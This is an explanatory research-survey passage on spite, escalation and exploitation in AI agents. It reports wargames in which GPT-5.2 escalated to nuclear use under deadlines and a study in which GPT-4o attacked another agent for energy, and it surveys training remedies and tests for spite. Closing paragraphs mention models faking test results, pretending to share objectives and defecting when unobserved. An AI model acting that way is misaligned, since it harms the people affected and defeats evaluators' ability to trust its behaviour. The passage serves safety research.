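Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced that it would act with restraint, and then did. Its opponents learned they could escalate safely, and it lost every game against them. When it played a copy of itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory.

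With a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. On Payne's scale, nuclear signalling starts at 125 and tactical nuclear use at 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, when its opponent expected a conventional attack.

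GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice, once from level 725 and once from level 950. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available.

These results support the worry about exploitation. Macé and colleagues expect rivals to react little to changes in how spiteful an agent is, partly because they can't see its motives. GPT-5.2's opponents couldn't see its motives either, but they saw what it did turn after turn and used that to take advantage of it. They then relied on its reputation for too long.

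Payne suggests that training on human ratings may have made GPT-5.2 a "conditional pacifist" that avoids escalation until the pressure is high enough. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training. It is also hard to tell whether the model had learned to avoid escalation only in situations that resembled its training, or whether its restraint was real but limited. An agent that puts limited weight on the harm it does will accept more harm when it has more to lose.

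The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. The prompts also gave the leaders personalities and told some of them that their opportunity might not come again. The models were playing competitive roles in games with a winner and a loser, so their choices are not evidence that they wanted the other side to suffer.

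Other experiments also suggest that restraint can depend on how researchers describe a situation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials when energy was running out, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. The five other models never attacked. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only six trials of each kind.

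In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated almost every time in a prisoner's dilemma whose moves were named "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the experimenters renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an inconsistent mixture. A developer who tested only the familiar wording would have overestimated how firmly cooperation was built in.

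### Remedies and what researchers have tried

Macé and colleagues propose changing what training rewards, which games it includes and which examples it uses. Researchers have tried some of these changes, though usually without measuring spite.

The best-tested proposal is to reward agents for helping others. The copies in *Avalon-M1* became less spiteful towards other groups, though their shared reward may not have been the cause. Rewarding help can also leave agents open to exploitation, as happened when Piche and colleagues trained models on the sum of both players' payoffs.

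Scoring agents by absolute instead of relative performance removes the incentive to give up points just to make a rival lose more. It doesn't remove the incentive to gain points by exploiting a rival, and in a two-player zero-sum game it changes nothing. Researchers could test this remedy by training two sets of agents on the same games, one for absolute scores and one for rank, and then comparing how often they fight in new games.

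Developers could also use fewer zero-sum games, but some researchers are using more. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new families of zero-sum games to train other models. These games are attractive because a program can determine who won, models can play an unlimited number of them, and a model that plays against itself always has an equally strong opponent. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, first learned from records of a larger model playing the games, which raised its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Playing against itself then raised the score to 64.9.

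Most of that gain may not have required competition. When Li and colleagues replaced the games in the first stage with the same amount of ordinary reasoning material from the same larger model, the score was 60.8, only 1.7 points lower.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison by training separate copies of Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, on a simple form of poker, and on a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which the players share one score. On reasoning benchmarks, the original model averaged 60.7. The copy trained on noughts and crosses averaged 63.5, the one trained on Hanabi 62.1, and the one trained on poker 61.4. A model trained on all three games averaged 62.8 and did well at both competitive and cooperative games. These results give little reason to think useful training has to be zero-sum.

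The copy trained on noughts and crosses also got better at Hanabi, but this rules out only extreme hostility. Hanabi players share a score, so an agent with weight *a* values a score of *s* at (1 + *a*)*s* and aims for a high score as long as *a* is above −1. Competitive training could still have made the copy somewhat spiteful.

Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) proposes the missing experiment of comparing models trained only on zero-sum games with models also trained on cooperative or mixed games, to see when spite develops. Macé and colleagues would remove zero-sum training except where it serves safety, as in debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. They would also remove games like chicken, where spite can benefit a player by acting as a commitment.

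Filtering out examples of vengeance is hard because a filter that removed all retaliation would also remove tit for tat. The closest thing to a test of such filtering in a commercial model is Anthropic's change to Claude's training after Opus 4.7, which was accompanied by weaker bargaining. The change removed a type of training, not examples of revenge, so it is better evidence of the possible drawbacks of filtering than of whether filtering would reduce spite.

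Another proposal is to search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour in them. One way to find such situations is to train an adversary whose reward rises when the tested agent's falls. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) finds that in a cooperative game such an adversary sabotages play whatever its partner does, even at its own expense, so the partner cannot improve. The paper proposes a training method meant to stop the adversary from acting against its own interests.

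All these remedies depend on a good test for spite, which could be based on the bargaining problem. If an agent refuses 46 but accepts 47 when a fight would leave both sides with 40, the weight it puts on the other side's payoff is close to −0.5. For the test to work, the agent would have to believe that the negotiation was anonymous and would never be repeated. Because wording and deadlines matter so much, testers should also vary the story, the labels and the time limit. Hammond and colleagues suggest adding situations in which an agent has a chance to defect and seems to be unobserved.

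Passing such tests may not be enough, because training may change behaviour only in the kinds of cases that testers can check. Forethought doubts that fine-tuning a model on situations people can construct will reliably affect what it does in strange ones, where people may no longer be in control. It suggests, as a last resort, training several models under different conditions and using the one that tests best, but warns that a model might work out what the testers want and fake it.

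Macé and colleagues are unsure whether developers could reduce spite in a system whose goals had already gone wrong. If habits from early training become lasting goals, developers would have to predict which habits will form and what goals they will become. If early habits don't matter, the outcome depends on the final training objective and the kinds of solution that networks tend to find. A less competitive objective could then help, unless the system had goals of its own and was only pretending to share the objective.

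Forethought also discusses a way to limit the damage when bargaining fails. An agent could adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that hardly affects its behaviour but gives others something harmless to threaten. If another agent carries out the threat, the first agent loses something that matters less to the people it serves. This should work best against agents that make threats to gain something, since they only need the other side to take the threat seriously. An agent that wants to do harm for its own sake might ignore the surrogate goal and attack what those people value most.
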